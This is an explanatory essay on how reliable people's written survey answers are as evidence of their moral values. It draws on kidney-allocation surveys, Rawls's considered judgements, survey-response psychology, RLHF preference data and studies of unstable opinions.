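# How reliable are people's written answers as a guide to their moral values?

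## What it means to ask people for their values in writing

Survey researchers, psychologists, economists and AI developers often want to know what people value, and they usually ask in writing. The person reads a question and returns a written answer, a rating or a choice. The text channel is this exchange, with nothing else passing between the two sides. An elicitation is any procedure for getting people to express their preferences or values. People who run elicitations generally treat the answers as evidence of what people value, while critics object that the answers are unprincipled, contradictory and hurried.

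A survey about kidney patients makes a good test case. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) recruited 289 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine that they had one kidney to give and two patients who needed it. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. These traits combine into eight profiles, which make 28 pairs. Each participant was paid a dollar to choose who should get the kidney in all 28 pairs. Participants chose the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons that included that profile.

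The researchers wanted to use these marks in kidney exchanges, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. When several sets tied, Freedman and colleagues broke the tie with weights estimated from the survey. In simulations, the weights affected outcomes almost entirely through the ranking of patients they implied. The ranking mattered chiefly for patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types, whose chances of a transplant rose or dropped significantly. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept and wrote that a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policymakers and the exchange's participants.

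Suppose a participant marks the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old. She may want the organ to yield as many years of life as possible, or she may think the older patient has already had a fair share of life. Or she may have assumed that a 70-year-old would not survive the operation, in which case her mark reflects a medical belief rather than a view about age. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports similar variety in interviews about kidney allocation. Some participants gave priority to whoever would gain most, some to whoever needed the transplant most urgently, and many were wary of features that could bring in unfair treatment. Most combined several such considerations. A single mark is compatible with any of these reasons, and all 28 marks together would show how heavily age counts with her but not why it does.

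### Values, preferences and considered judgements

A preference ranks options, such as one patient over another. A value is a belief about what is good or bad, or about what people ought to promote, and it can be the reason for a preference. But a person can easily prefer something without valuing it. A smoker, for example, may prefer a cigarette to no cigarette and see nothing good in smoking.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. It could follow a person's instructions literally, as in the story of King Midas. It could follow the intentions behind the instructions, or the person's revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour. It could follow informed preferences, which are those the person would have if they were rational and knew the facts. It could serve the person's interests, meaning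 what is objectively good for them. Or it could follow values, doing what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours values, partly because preferences are a poor moral guide. People want things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should live, and those who have had few opportunities often learn to want little. He concedes that in practice "values" has to mean people's beliefs about value.

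The kidney mark is a stated preference, which is what a person says or marks as preferred, as opposed to what they choose when the choice has consequences. No patient's treatment depends on it. Researchers could observe behaviour instead, but as Gabriel points out, preferences inferred from behaviour (revealed preferences) give reliable information only about choices that people meet in real life, and the rare cases, such as emergencies, can be the morally important ones. Hardly anyone who takes a kidney survey will ever allocate a kidney, so researchers who want to know what such people think about it more or less have to ask.

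Not every answer deserves the same weight, though. The political philosopher John Rawls tried to say which moral judgements count as evidence, and his *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) sets seven conditions for what he named a considered judgement:

1. The judge is immune from the foreseeable consequences of the judgement, such as punishment for deciding one way rather than the other.
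2. The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, which excludes hypothetical cases. Preferably it is also not especially difficult and is likely to come up in ordinary life.
4. The judge has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the judgement.
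6. The judgement is stable: competent judges have decided similar cases the same way at other times and places.
7. The judge reached it without consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. Rawls wanted to test principles against judgements, and the test would be circular if the principles had produced the judgements.

The kidney mark does well on self-interest, since the participant earns her dollar whomever she picks. It does badly on the rest. The case is hypothetical, she gets one sentence of facts about each patient, and she hears from neither of them. Her click doesn't record how certain she felt, and one session cannot show whether she would choose the same way next month or whether other competent judges would agree with her. A participant who applied the rule "younger first" to all 28 pairs would fail the condition about principles, even though she would arguably have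 shown the researchers her values more clearly than anyone else in the sample.

Rawls later relaxed the standard. *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) describes considered judgements as those that people make under conditions favourable to the sense of justice. It excludes judgements that people make with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises these conditions as having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. The later account also drops the 1951 version's ban on hypothetical cases. This makes it more useful for surveys, because the ban would exclude nearly every moral dilemma that researchers have put to people. In this looser sense, a considered judgement is one that a person makes with the relevant facts, enough time and no distorting pressure, and then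 stands by.

Philosophers disagree about whether to exclude hesitant judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgement likely to be given up later but is no reason to exclude it at the start. One example in the entry is someone with far-right commitments who is faintly and uncertainly drawn to equality. A rule that admits only confident judgements would keep the commitments and discard the attraction to equality. A survey that dropped every unsure answer would risk doing the same.

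Even a considered judgement is only a starting point. In the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person compares her judgements about cases with principles that might explain them, and revises either until the two agree. In the narrow form, she considers only principles that already fit her judgements fairly well and smooths out the irregularities. In the wide form, the one Rawls thought moral philosophy should care about, she weighs every set of principles she might plausibly adopt, along with the arguments for each, and may end up with views far from those she began with. He doubted that anyone could ever complete this process. A changed answer is therefore not in itself a bad sign, since the person may have found a reason to change it, but it is a problem if nothing relevant has changed.

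### From the question to the recorded answer

Roger Tourangeau divided the process of answering a question into four steps, each of which can go wrong separately. The respondent has to understand the question, recall whatever bears on it, form a judgement if the question calls for one, and select a response. Tourangeau described these steps in his contribution to Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers* (1984), written for a seminar of cognitive scientists and survey researchers.

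People misunderstand even plain factual questions. Asked whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks, some count back fourteen days and others take the current calendar week plus the one before. *The Psychology of Survey Response*, a later book by Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, divides understanding into several parts. According to Effortmark's *Book review*, the respondent has to attend to the question and its instructions, grasp its logical form, identify what information it seeks and link its key terms to the right concepts. Readers also fill gaps from what they already know, and Tourangeau warns that they do not sharply distinguish what a text implies from what it merely makes likely. "Skin cancer in remission" may suggest a cured patient to one participant and a dying one to another. The two are then answering different questions, so a difference in their answers can be mistaken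 for a moral disagreement.

Recall is just as selective. Before the kidney survey, Freedman and colleagues had asked 100 other people to name features that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account. Eighty answers fell under age and only nine under criminal record. The researchers cautioned that these counts reflect what happened to occur to people, and that perhaps 30 would have said yes to criminal record if asked about it directly. The researchers had also mentioned age as an example in the instructions.

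At the judgement step, the respondent has to draw a conclusion from what she has recalled. For the doctor's visit, she decides whether a half-remembered appointment falls within the two weeks. For the kidney, she weighs forty years of age against five drinks a day, a comparison she has probably never made before.

When people write down their values, they may leave things out to avoid embarrassment or change an answer to please whoever is asking. The form may also lack an option that matches what they think. If it asks which of two patients should get a kidney and offers only their names, a participant who finds them equally deserving, or who would rather toss a coin, still has to mark one. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) used a similar kidney question to study indecision. It notes that earlier work of this kind had concentrated on strict preferences, where one option beats the other.

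Tourangeau did not claim that everyone follows the steps in order. Some respondents pick an answer before the question has ended. His later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018), finds the model still productive but says it neglects motivation and social pressure. For these, he points to research on conversation and on satisficing, which means giving the first acceptable answer instead of working out the best one.

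### Reliability and validity

A written answer is a good measure of someone's values only if it is reliable and valid. Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and validity is how far it captures what it is meant to capture. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested reliability by repeating kidney allocation questions over two weeks. It gives the example of a doctor who says one day that equity matters more than efficiency and the next day says the reverse, although nothing relevant has changed. Nobody could tell from these answers which policy the doctor prefers, or whether the doctor prefers either.

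Unreliability sets a limit on validity, and the limit has an exact form. Suppose that an observed score X is the sum of a stable part T and an error E that varies at random from one occasion to the next. The reliability of X is then the share of its variance that comes from the stable part, Var(T)/Var(X). Suppose the same of a second measure, Y. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y. They do inflate both variances, and the correlation divides by the square roots of those. Hence:

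observed correlation = correlation of the stable parts × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose a moral questionnaire has a reliability of 0.64 and is compared with a perfect record of what the same people do when the choice is real. The highest possible observed correlation is then √(0.64 × 1) = 0.8. If the record of behaviour also has a reliability of only 0.64, the maximum falls to 0.64.

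The rule holds only when errors are unrelated. Two questions with the same slanted wording can push answers in the same direction and lift the correlation above the ceiling. Reliability is also different from the percentage of people who repeat their answer. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two patients will match her previous choice half the time, even though her answers have a reliability of zero.

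High reliability does not guarantee that answers reflect a person's values. A participant who believes that no 70-year-old survives a transplant will choose the younger patient in every session, and her consistent answers will reflect a mistake about medicine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give an example from the rating of AI systems. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may give consistent ratings on repeated tests that measure something other than what the developers wanted. Asking the rater again will not expose the problem; somebody has to find out how the rater understands the word. Moral values are even harder to check because there is no flawless record to compare the answers with. The closest substitute is the person's considered judgement, which researchers seldom have.

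### Written judgements in the training of AI

AI developers collect such answers in bulk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators, whom developers pay to rate or compare a system's outputs, typically read two replies to the same request and mark the better one. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those marks. In the usual design, the reward model gives each reply a score and converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores mean an annotator is equally likely to pick either reply, and a gap of about 1.1 means a 75% chance of picking the higher-scoring one. Boerstler and colleagues used the same kind of equation to turn choices between kidney patients into weights for age-like features such as years of life gained. Finally, the developers use the reward model's predictions in place of annotators' marks to train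 the language model to produce replies that score highly.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference about the replies, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They think this is a reasonable approximation when one reply is clearly better, but a much less reliable one for questions about harm, political neutrality or controversial advice. The scoring equation cannot distinguish cases where these assumptions hold from cases where they don't. Annotators who have no opinion and click at random produce the same even split as annotators who read both replies closely and find them equally good, so the reward model learns the same thing from both.

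## The argument that people's answers are a poor guide to their values

Training an AI system on people's answers makes sense only if the answers are good evidence of what people value, and the researchers who do it seldom argue for this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, which they drew from the most-cited work building on four influential papers. Most of the 94 did not define values and relied on preferences as a stand-in. The case against relying on people's answers runs as follows:

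1. People have little access to the principles behind their moral judgements.
2. Their judgements conflict with one another.
3. They answer quickly, by intuition more than by reasoning.
4. Prompting, such as asking them to reflect or to give reasons, does not cure these faults.
5. Therefore, their written answers are poor evidence of their considered values.

The premises come from different people. Muehlhauser and Helm defend the claims about access and conflict in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at the AI company OpenAI, expected quick, intuitive answers but thought that better questions might help, so they would not accept the claim about prompting. That claim has the least support of the four. One critic, in an online exchange about human oversight of AI, argued that trying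 to make people more accurate was doomed because people are inconsistent even in neutral settings and their conclusions depend on accidents such as what they have read. These complaints would apply equally to spoken interviews. Whether writing adds faults of its own is a separate question.

The premises also don't establish the conclusion. An answer is evidence of a value to the extent that people who hold the value are more likely to give that answer than people who don't. Suppose that people who would favour the younger kidney patient on reflection mark her 70% of the time, and that people who would treat the two patients as equals mark her 50% of the time. A mark for her is then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely to come from someone in the first group. An observer who initially thought the two groups equally likely should now put the probability that the person belongs to the first group at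 about 58%, so the answer is weak evidence of the person's values. Critics have to show that the faults bring this ratio close to 1, or that they push answers in a wrong direction so regularly that an observer would misread them. People's inability to state their principles doesn't by itself show either of these things.

### What people know about their own values

Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, were worried about a machine powerful enough to impose a moral code on everyone. In their thought experiment, a genie announces that it will return in fifty years and enforce, literally and for ever, whatever consistent set of moral principles people give it. If they ask it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one pleasant experience. If they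 ask it to minimise suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm took the horror of such outcomes as a sign that nobody has yet written down a moral theory that captures what people want.

Muehlhauser and Helm then turn to psychology for stronger evidence. In one experiment, participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and readily explained a choice they had not made. Some who had picked a solemn-looking woman praised the smile of the woman in the other photograph. Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When researchers showed the command "walk" to his right hemisphere, he got up and said he wanted a drink, an explanation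 that came from his left hemisphere, which had not received the command. They conclude that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and often get them wrong.

These findings cast more doubt on people's explanations than on their choices. The participants presumably did find the first face more attractive when they pointed to it, but their accepting the other face a moment later suggests that the preference was weak. In a kidney survey, this would mean trusting the reasons people write in a comment box less than their choice of patient.

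Muehlhauser and Helm extend the point to morality with studies in which the smell of fresh bread, a faint bad smell or a feeling of cleanliness affected moral judgements. This is the weaker part of their case. The work they cite for pleasant smells is, according to its title, about task performance and helping, not moral judgements. Independent groups also need to replicate findings about such slight influences before they can support much of a conclusion.

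They conclude that human values are complex and difficult to specify, which is a more modest claim than that people cannot write them down. The claim is also about a full specification that a machine could follow in every situation, and a survey requires much less than that. Askell explained the difference in a 2018 talk with the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing a person over while shaking their hand is needless harm, but pushing them to the ground to save them from a car is not. Nearly everyone can tell the two apart, but hardly anyone could write a rule that covers all such cases.

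### Asking about cases instead of principles

If people can judge cases better than they can state rules, researchers can ask about cases. Irving and Askell proposed doing this on a large scale by asking people whether one action or outcome is better than another and training an AI system on the answers, much as in RLHF. If people answered every question reliably and accurately, only the machine learning would remain uncertain.

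Askell said that with the methods of the time, developers might need millions or tens of millions of short interactions. She thought that learning people's reasons would reduce the number of questions. For example, a developer who knows roughly how much people like to eat at a meal doesn't need to ask whether they would prefer an omelette or a thousand hot dogs.

Irving and Askell did not expect people to answer well. They thought that direct answers would mostly reflect what psychologists call Type 1 thinking, which is fast and relies on rules of thumb, whereas they wanted a combination of this with slow, deliberate Type 2 thinking. They listed three more obstacles:

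- People may lack the knowledge a question requires, as when a layperson has to say whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice.
- The question may be too complicated for anyone to work out, such as what the best transit system for a city would be.
- The right answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Researchers could learn the local standard by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return.

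The obstacles of knowledge and complexity are not really about values. A layperson who can't tell whether a surgeon was negligent may still have a clear view of what surgeons owe their patients, and an expert could supply the missing facts. Irving and Askell also held that a right answer exists in all these cases. They took it to be the answer the person would give in reflective equilibrium, with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a helpful way.

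Irving and Askell hoped to get better answers by changing the question. Researchers could ask which of two answers a person prefers in light of a particular argument, instead of asking only "Do you prefer A or B?" The method they discuss at length is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. Whether arguments help may depend on the judge. Askell suggested that there is a threshold of rationality and goodness. People above it would correct a decision after learning that it was biased, and their later answers would be better. People below it might respond to appeals to their worst instincts and get worse. She called this speculative, and neither she nor Irving claimed to know which side most people are on. If the threshold exists, the claim that prompting doesn't help would be true of some people and false of others.

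### Taking reflective wishes as the target

Muehlhauser and Helm responded to their own doubts differently, by changing what counts as a person's values. They began with desires about desires. Someone may want cake and also wish she didn't want it. Perhaps, then, a machine should serve the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had acquired their desires in ways they approve of, rather than the values they have now. Philosophers call such accounts ideal preference theories.

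Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had proposed a version for AI in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. As Muehlhauser and Helm quote him, it is what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. "Extrapolated" means that the AI would work out how people's wishes would develop under these conditions, and "coherent" means that it would follow the wishes that converge. People's views on how their wishes should be extrapolated and interpreted would count too. In the kidney survey, the procedure would first correct the participant's mistaken belief that no 70-year-old survives a transplant, then work out whom the participant wants to help.

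Muehlhauser and Helm thought that such a procedure would leave room for moral progress, might resolve contradictions within a person and might bring different people's values closer together. They acknowledged that nobody has settled which method of extrapolation to use or whose values to extrapolate, and that nobody knows whether the results would converge or whether a computer could carry out the process. They thought the clause about growing up together was especially vulnerable. Also, nobody can observe an extrapolated wish, so the proposal describes what an elicitation should aim at without providing a way to measure it.

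There is some evidence on whether the public would accept such a target. Before the release of ChatGPT, researchers asked 1,000 people in the United States how a very capable AI should get its instructions. They described a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker, and offered five options for each:

- whatever the company that built it wants;
- what a wide range of people say they prefer when the AI asks them;
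- the values of the people using it;
- what its users would do if they had a very long time to think;
- whatever the AI believes would turn out best for society, after considering many possible outcomes.

Leaving the choice to the company did badly throughout, especially when people were asked which AI they would trust. Following the users' values did well except with the government adviser. The options that involved reflection generally did better than the others, and the one about society did well in every setting.

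This survey gives at most mild support for extrapolating people's wishes. Under the option about society, the AI reflects on outcomes rather than working out what people would come to want, and an instruction to do what is best for everyone is hard to object to. The participants also found the scenarios difficult, and the researchers had to rewrite the descriptions through four trial runs before people showed they understood what kind of AI was meant. The survey itself relies on written answers, so anyone who accepts the argument against them has to discount it as well.

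### Whether answers to dilemmas contain enough

Matthew Barnett defended a much less demanding target in a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett took this as evidence that people at MIRI had overestimated the difficulty of the value identification problem, the problem of producing an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. He argued that anyone could ask GPT-4 which outcomes were good and get replies approaching an average person's judgement, "albeit in a text format", but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

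Barnett thought that a function about as good as ordinary human judgement was good enough, and that MIRI's own writings implied the same standard. In an early essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a building asks a genie to get her farther away from it, and the genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Barnett took the wish to be missing judgements that the wisher already had, such as that his mother should be alive and unhurt, rather than the conclusions of some ideal self. He saw extrapolated volition as something to hope for once people have solved the rest of the problem, not as a minimum for avoiding catastrophe.

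A critic replied under the post that Barnett had picked the easy part. Most people know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, and so does GPT-4. The critic said the hard part is identifying goals that would still be good if an extremely powerful system pursued them, and that people's answers to ethical dilemmas hardly contain their ability to work out what a good future looks like. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at this too, and asked for an example of moral reflection that people can do but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. The critic doubted that ordinary people can name such goals directly, and so did not accept the premise of the request, but thought sufficiently careful people might manage it indirectly by specifying a process that would find them.

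Another participant suspected that the two sides meant different things by "human values", with Barnett meaning roughly what people say when asked and his critics meaning what extrapolation would produce. That seems right, and it shows how the critics' objection differs from the argument that people's answers are unreliable. Even if a person answered every dilemma exactly as she would after long thought, her answers might not reveal how she would change her mind in a situation that none of the questions covered.

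An experiment could test how incomplete people's answers are. Researchers could fit a model to people's answers to ordinary dilemmas, then use it to predict what the same people would conclude, after long deliberation, about unfamiliar kinds of questions. Accurate predictions would make Barnett's position look much stronger. If the model were accurate only for familiar cases, the critic would have a point even about people who never contradict themselves.

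### Whether the conclusion follows

People can contradict themselves even when their values are consistent. Suppose a participant ranks patients A, B and C in that order, but has a one in five chance of marking the wrong patient each time she compares two. If her slips are independent, her answers will be circular (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) 16% of the time. Repeating the questions can show whether slips caused the circle, because slips vary between repetitions, whereas a stable conflict in her values produces the same circle each time. The kidney survey by Boerstler and colleagues allows this comparison, since only the order of presentation varied across its ten sessions.

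Not every error is random, however. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that one system in the brain evaluates outcomes while another repeats whatever worked before, and that the second sometimes overrides the first. A person might have consistent values that her choices regularly fail to express. Repeating the questions would not expose such an error, and researchers could not tell it from a value by looking at her choices alone. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that neuroscientists would learn to predict when the second system takes over. Robert Sugden, whom Irving and Askell quote, rejects the idea that a person is a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing the errors may not leave a consistent ranking.

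Values can also conflict without anyone having made a mistake. As Smart and colleagues explain, value monists think a single good, such as happiness, accounts for the value of everything else, while pluralists think several things are good in themselves. On the pluralist view, a doctor who cares about both equity and efficiency will feel torn between them however carefully she thinks. *The self-unalignment problem* gives the example of someone who asks an AI assistant to make them more productive at work. The assistant could succeed by making them stop caring about friends, family and art, but that would serve one part of the person and harm the others. To tell a conflict of values from an error, researchers could show people their two conflicting answers side by side. Someone who made a slip will usually withdraw one of them, while someone with two values will tend to stand by both and regret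 whatever they have to give up.

People may also hold a principle that they can't state. Irving and Askell write that people have "fuzzy access to approximate rules". Similarly, most native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks. Researchers can look for an unstated principle by fitting a rule to half of a person's answers and using it to predict the other half. Accurate predictions would show a pattern, but the pattern could be a bias, such as a habit of marking whichever patient comes first. For the rule to count as her principle, the person would also have to recognise it, when shown it, as a reason she accepts. If no rule predicted her answers better than chance, the critics' claim that answers are unprincipled would be much harder to reject.

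The claim about prompting is the easiest to test directly, and some evidence from outside ethics goes against it. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites consumer research in which prompting people to reflect on their preferences led them to report those preferences more accurately. That finding may not carry over to moral values, because researchers cannot check them against a later purchase. Asking people whether they are satisfied with the process does not replace that check. In *What are human values* (2024), a language model interviewed 500 Americans about their values, and 89% felt the process had represented them well, but people can feel well represented by an answer they would give up after another hour's thought. A better test would randomly assign people to answer with or without prompting, and later give all of them the facts,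 the opposing arguments and plenty of time. If prompting helps, the prompted answers should be closer to the judgements people eventually stand by.

Researchers who want to know people's idealised values still need their ordinary answers. Someone can agree with *Justice After Identity* (2026) that human preferences are evidence relevant to alignment but not its final standard, and still need that evidence. To estimate what a person would want if she knew more, researchers have to start from what she wants now and from her views about which changes in her would be improvements. Even the proposal to consult the brain directly relies on such views, because Muehlhauser and Helm single out the system that evaluates outcomes on the grounds that people would endorse it on reflection. These estimates are possible only if present judgements carry some information, and then it matters how much the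 result depends on the starting point. Researchers could give similar groups the same arguments in different orders, or different but equally good reading lists, and see whether they end up with similar views. If they did not, there might be no single set of considered values for their first answers to be evidence of.

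## Answers formed when the question is asked, and how they change when it is asked again

A written answer is evidence of a person's values only if it reflects something she held before she read the question. Some respondents may have had no opinion, or may have formed one on the spot. A single answer doesn't show whether this happened, because an improvised choice of one kidney patient over another looks the same as a settled one. Researchers have therefore asked the same people the same questions again to see which answers change.

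### Opinions that people did not have

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers interviewed the same American voters and repeated many of their questions about policy. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. Answers four years apart matched almost as closely as answers two years apart, so gradual changes of mind don't explain this well. If people had been slowly changing their views, the answers four years apart should have matched much less closely.

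Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on many of the questions and picked a side anyway. He later called such answers non-attitudes. His figures suggest roughly how common they could have been. If a share s of people always repeat their answer and the rest toss a coin each time, the proportion who give the same answer twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to his figure of 0.65 gives s = 0.3, so 30% of people would have a firm opinion on the typical question and 70% would have none.

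Loyalty to a political party was far more stable than any opinion on policy. Among the policy questions, those about school desegregation and fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs drew some of the steadier answers. The least stable answers were about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and utilities, which Converse thought most people had probably never considered before and would not consider again until the next interview. He attributed these differences to how directly a question concerned a group that people could picture. The kidney survey is a mixed case by that standard, because anyone can picture two sick people but few people have thought about how many drinks a day should offset a forty-year difference in age.

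A more direct test is to ask about something that doesn't exist. George Bishop and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third of people gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The Washington Post repeated the exercise in 1995 and got opinions from about four people in ten. More people answered when the question mentioned that President Clinton, or the Republicans in Congress, wanted the act repealed, and supporters of each party tended to side with their own party.

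The partisan answers were not random, because someone who has never heard of an act can still base her answer on whether she trusts the politicians who want to repeal it. Her answer is fairly good evidence of her party loyalty but worthless as evidence of her view of the act. A moral survey can have the same problem. For example, a participant who has no view about obesity and organ transplants may answer from a general feeling about people who look after themselves.

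Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that Converse was wrong to blame respondents for their unstable answers, because the questions were vague. Once Achen had corrected for measurement error, the opinions behind the answers looked very stable. But the correction treats every change between interviews as measurement error. If some of the change occurs because a person is drawn to both sides, the correction removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

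### Preferences put together on the spot

People can also lack a ready answer about things they know well and care a lot about. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants chose between the bets and, separately, named the lowest price they would accept for each.

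Many participants chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. These answers contradict each other, since a person who would rather have the safer bet should not demand more money for giving up the other. Psychologists call this pattern a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained it by how people arrive at each answer. When people name a price, they start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and adjust it too little for the chance of losing. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning.

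The opposite reversal was rare, though careless mistakes would have produced both kinds about equally often. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott found the reversals again in 1979 when they ran the experiment with real money, although they had suspected that the effect depended on people having nothing at stake.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often form a preference while answering, and that the method of asking helps shape it. This differs from a non-attitude, because the participants knew that they liked money and disliked losing it. But they had no fixed rate for trading a better chance of winning against a bigger prize, and the two tasks led them to different rates. A participant in the kidney survey may likewise care about both years of life and fairness, but have no rate for trading one against the other until the form makes her choose.

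Researchers find the conflict only by asking in two ways, as they do when they vary the wording of a question. Repeating either task will not expose it, because people can be perfectly consistent within each task.

### Answers as samples of what a person thinks

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, by John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992), proposes an explanation for unstable answers that doesn't assume people have no opinions. In its model, most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, where a consideration is anything that might incline them one way or the other. When they read a question, only some of these come to mind, partly by chance and partly because of what they have recently heard or thought about. They answer according to the balance of those few.

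Suppose someone holds ten considerations about giving younger patients priority, six for and four against. Each time she is asked, three come to mind, drawn at random with replacement (so the same one can come up more than once), and she follows the majority. The chance that all three are for is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are for is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so she answers "for" 64.8% of the time. If she is asked on two independent occasions, her answers differ with probability 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or 45.6%, even though she holds the same ten considerations both times.

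In this model, how often she changes her answer depends heavily on how mixed her considerations are. If she had nine for and one against, she would answer "for" 97.2% of the time and give different answers on two occasions only 5.4% of the time. Drawing more considerations helps only modestly. If nine considerations from her original mix of ten came to mind instead of three, again with replacement, she would answer "for" 73.3% of the time and give different answers on two occasions 39% of the time.

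Her single answer is still weak evidence of which way she leans. Someone with the opposite balance, four for and six against, would answer "for" 35.2% of the time, so she is 1.84 times as likely as that person to give that answer (0.648/0.352).

Converse's figure of 13 in 20 fits this account as well as his own. If nobody answered at random and everybody leaned to one side, giving their usual answer 77% of the time, the same 65% would give the same answer twice. With only two possible answers, a third interview wouldn't distinguish between the accounts, since both predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer all three times. Researchers need other evidence, such as what people were thinking about. When interviewers for the American National Election Studies invited people to discuss standard policy questions, those people regularly raised considerations on both sides. This favours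 the view that people have mixed considerations rather than none, although an invitation to talk may also lead them to think of points that had played no part in their answer.

The model was built for policy questions and may suit some attitudes better than others. Zaller later wrote that the larger theory he developed from it overlooks attitudes that are less conventional and harder to shape. Kinder (2006) argues in *Belief systems today* that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes people hold with conviction as to non-attitudes. Moral judgements are an obvious place to look for conviction. A person who calls capital punishment wrong one day and acceptable the next seems inconsistent in a way that someone who orders a different meal each day does not.

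### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Until recently, hardly anyone had checked whether people's moral judgements stay the same over time. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each story, someone could save five people by causing one person's death, for example by pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car. Participants rated whether the agent should do it from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 marked "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

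About half of the ratings changed, mostly by a small amount. On average 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant switched from saying the agent should act to saying the agent should not, or the reverse. The figure ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs to 20% for diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. People who crossed the midpoint moved 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. Their answers were therefore not just varying slightly around "neither", which they could have chosen if they were indifferent.

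Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated people's answers to each dilemma across the two sessions, and the average correlation was 0.66. Under the formula for the effect of unreliability, a measure with that reliability could not correlate above 0.81 with even a perfect record of what people value. Helzer and colleagues (2017) had also reported 0.66, but they correlated each person's average over five dilemmas. Such averages are normally steadier than single answers, so the two results are less alike than they look.

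To see how often people had changed their answers for a reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session 6 to 8 days later, and 241 people gave usable answers. Changes made for a reason should last, but participants who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness were weak predictors of who changed. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

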